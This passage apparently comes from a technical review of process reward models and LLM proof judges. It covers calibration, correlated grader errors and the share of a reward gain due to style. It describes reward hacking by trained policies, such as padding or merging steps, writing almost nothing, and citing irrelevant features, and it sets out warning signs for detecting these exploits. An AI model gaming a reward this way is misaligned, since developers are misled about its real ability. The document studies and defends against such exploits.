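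If you plant a known error in a proof, you don't have to guess where the fault is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct proofs that should lower the grade by a chosen number of points out of seven. Even then, two experts gave the same grade in only 58% of cases, though they were within a point of each other in 85%.

A formal proof checker gives the firmest evidence, but its verdict is reliable only if the translation into formal language is accurate. *SymDiag* (2026) notes that PRM scores and related training signals generally don't distinguish reasoning errors from translation or formatting errors. For *TaoBench* (2026), experts reviewed 150 textbook exercises rewritten to use Lean's standard mathematics library and corrected 11.

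### How much of a reward gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues used rewording to study the policy they had trained on the small Skywork PRM's scores. On problems from AIME 2025, which they had not used in training, the PRM's mean score was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained one. When they reworded the trained policy's solutions, the mean fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

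$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

They attribute this share to style and the rest to content.

The calculation assumes that rewording leaves the mathematics intact and doesn't lower scores by itself. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions as well would have tested the second assumption. The closest control is the paper's test on ordinary solutions, where rephrasing lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average score by only 0.02. However, the policy had trained on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which was much easier to manipulate in the paper's other tests. The style share would be 38% if rewording also lowered the untrained policy's score by 0.02, and 23% if it lowered the score by 0.08.

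Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so most of the remaining 57% probably came from features that rewording doesn't change, such as a solution's layout or the kinds of claims it makes, rather than from better reasoning.

### Calibration

If a PRM's score is supposed to be a chance of success, a developer can test whether the scores are accurate on average. A PRM is calibrated if, for example, 80% of continuations reach the right answer from the steps it scores at 0.8. Park and colleagues sort partial solutions into groups with similar scores and calculate

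$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{mean score}_b-\text{success rate}_b\bigr|$$

where n_b is the number of partial solutions in group b and n is the total.

If a PRM is calibrated, its average score shows how many disagreements to expect. In the invented audit, the check rejected 90 of the 650 high-scoring solutions. If their scores averaged 0.86, we would expect about 91 rejections, so 90 would be normal. If they averaged 0.97, we would expect only about 20, and the other 70 would need an explanation.

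A low calibration error, however, doesn't show that a PRM can rank solutions. A PRM that scored all 1,000 solutions 0.67 would have no calibration error, since the check accepted 670 of them, but its scores wouldn't distinguish between solutions. A badly calibrated PRM can still rank solutions perfectly, and best-of-N selection requires only the ranking.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's output layer to predict a range of likely success rates. The PRM was generally most overconfident about weak policies, but its largest errors on AIME problems were for two stronger policies distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For one of these, retraining reduced the error from 0.51 to 0.07.

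In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) proposed predicting the full distribution of success rates. Their method roughly halved the average error on AIME, but five of the six policies still had errors between 0.30 and 0.42. Their version of Park and colleagues' method left an error of 0.43 on a policy for which Park and colleagues reported 0.07. The two papers give different errors for the uncorrected PRM on that policy, 0.77 and 0.51, so the two teams probably measured error differently. It is therefore unclear how well calibration carries over to unfamiliar problems. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to changes in the kind of problem and can't fix a PRM that ranks solutions poorly.

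Both methods assume the answer check is correct. If the check often rejects fractions written as decimals, a PRM calibrated to it will probably score those solutions lower.

### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning that a model is exploiting the step reward is that the reward rises while accuracy on held-out questions stays flat or falls. Other measurements help identify the exploit.

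| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Length and step count both rise | The policy is padding its solutions |
| Step count falls to one while length holds steady | The policy is merging its steps |
| Length and step count fall towards zero | The policy is writing almost nothing |
| Entropy drops quickly towards zero | The policy is repeating itself or giving every question the same response |
| All solutions in most groups earn the same reward | The reward no longer teaches the policy anything |

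None of these signs is reliable by itself. In the access-control study, the policies that learned to cite irrelevant features also wrote shorter explanations. Their explanations shrank from 65 to 57 words in one run and from 68 to 58 in another, while the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. A developer who watched only length would have missed the padding. Falling entropy isn't always a bad sign either. Entropy fell slightly faster with PROF than with ordinary GRPO, yet PROF gave better accuracy.

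The last sign in the table appeared when the reward depended only on the allow-or-block decision, and 137 of 150 updates had no differences in reward to learn from.

The held-out set has to be large enough to show a decline. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 9 points with 30 questions and 2 points with 500. Tests also need to be frequent, because one of the collapses Cheng and colleagues recorded took only about five updates. Experts should also read some accepted solutions from time to time, because a growing share of lucky guesses can't be detected from accuracy alone.

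### When there is no answer to check

For proofs, a developer can still plant errors, reword solutions and have experts read samples of high- and low-scoring work. Using a language model as a second grader is less dependable. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement between graders on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large differences in grade count most. Their two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. When given only the problem and the proof, no model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53. Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme raised agreement by 0.06 on average, although some smaller models did worse with them. The test had only 48 proofs of six problems, so small differences between models mean little.

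PRMs didn't reliably help either. The researchers had each of four models grade every proof 16 times and used a PRM to pick one of the 16 gradings. Compared with grading once, using the RLHFlow PRM raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro but lowered it from 0.20 to 0.15 for Kimi K2.5.

Judges can be far too lenient. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with experts who had spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. If both rates cover the same proofs, at least about a quarter of the proofs Maverick passed were bad, and it passed at least about 70% of all the bad ones. A high score from such a judge is weak evidence that a proof is correct, though a low score may still be informative.

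*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that a judge doesn't need to be a strong model if it has a reference solution and only has to pass or fail a proof. That may not apply to giving partial credit, which Ospanov and colleagues tested.

### When two graders share a mistake

The judges that Iyengar tested often accepted the same wrong answers, and similar training could be one reason. Suppose the training texts contain many inequalities whose maximum occurs when all the variables are equal. A policy may learn to assume this without proof, and a PRM and a judge trained on similar texts may both accept the assumption. The answer check caught this mistake in the maximisation problem, but in a proof it might go undetected.

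Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this is about 3.5.

The more accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Suppose two such judges are each wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong on less than 1% of the items they agreed on. With a correlation of 0.56, they would be wrong on about 5% of those items, so the second judge would add little.

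Shared training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but no study has isolated it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of judge made mistakes in the same places. It lists shared training as one possible reason, along with overly literal reading and unstated grading conventions, and says its data cannot distinguish between them.

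A developer can measure how much two PRMs' errors overlap without knowing why they do. Suppose experts plant 200 errors and each PRM misses 92 of them. If the misses were independent, the PRMs would have about 42 in common. If they have 80 in common, they share a blind spot, and their agreement is weak evidence that a solution is sound. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate shared errors before relying on a consensus.

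Choosing more varied graders can reduce the overlap. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so a higher effective number did not always mean better verdicts.
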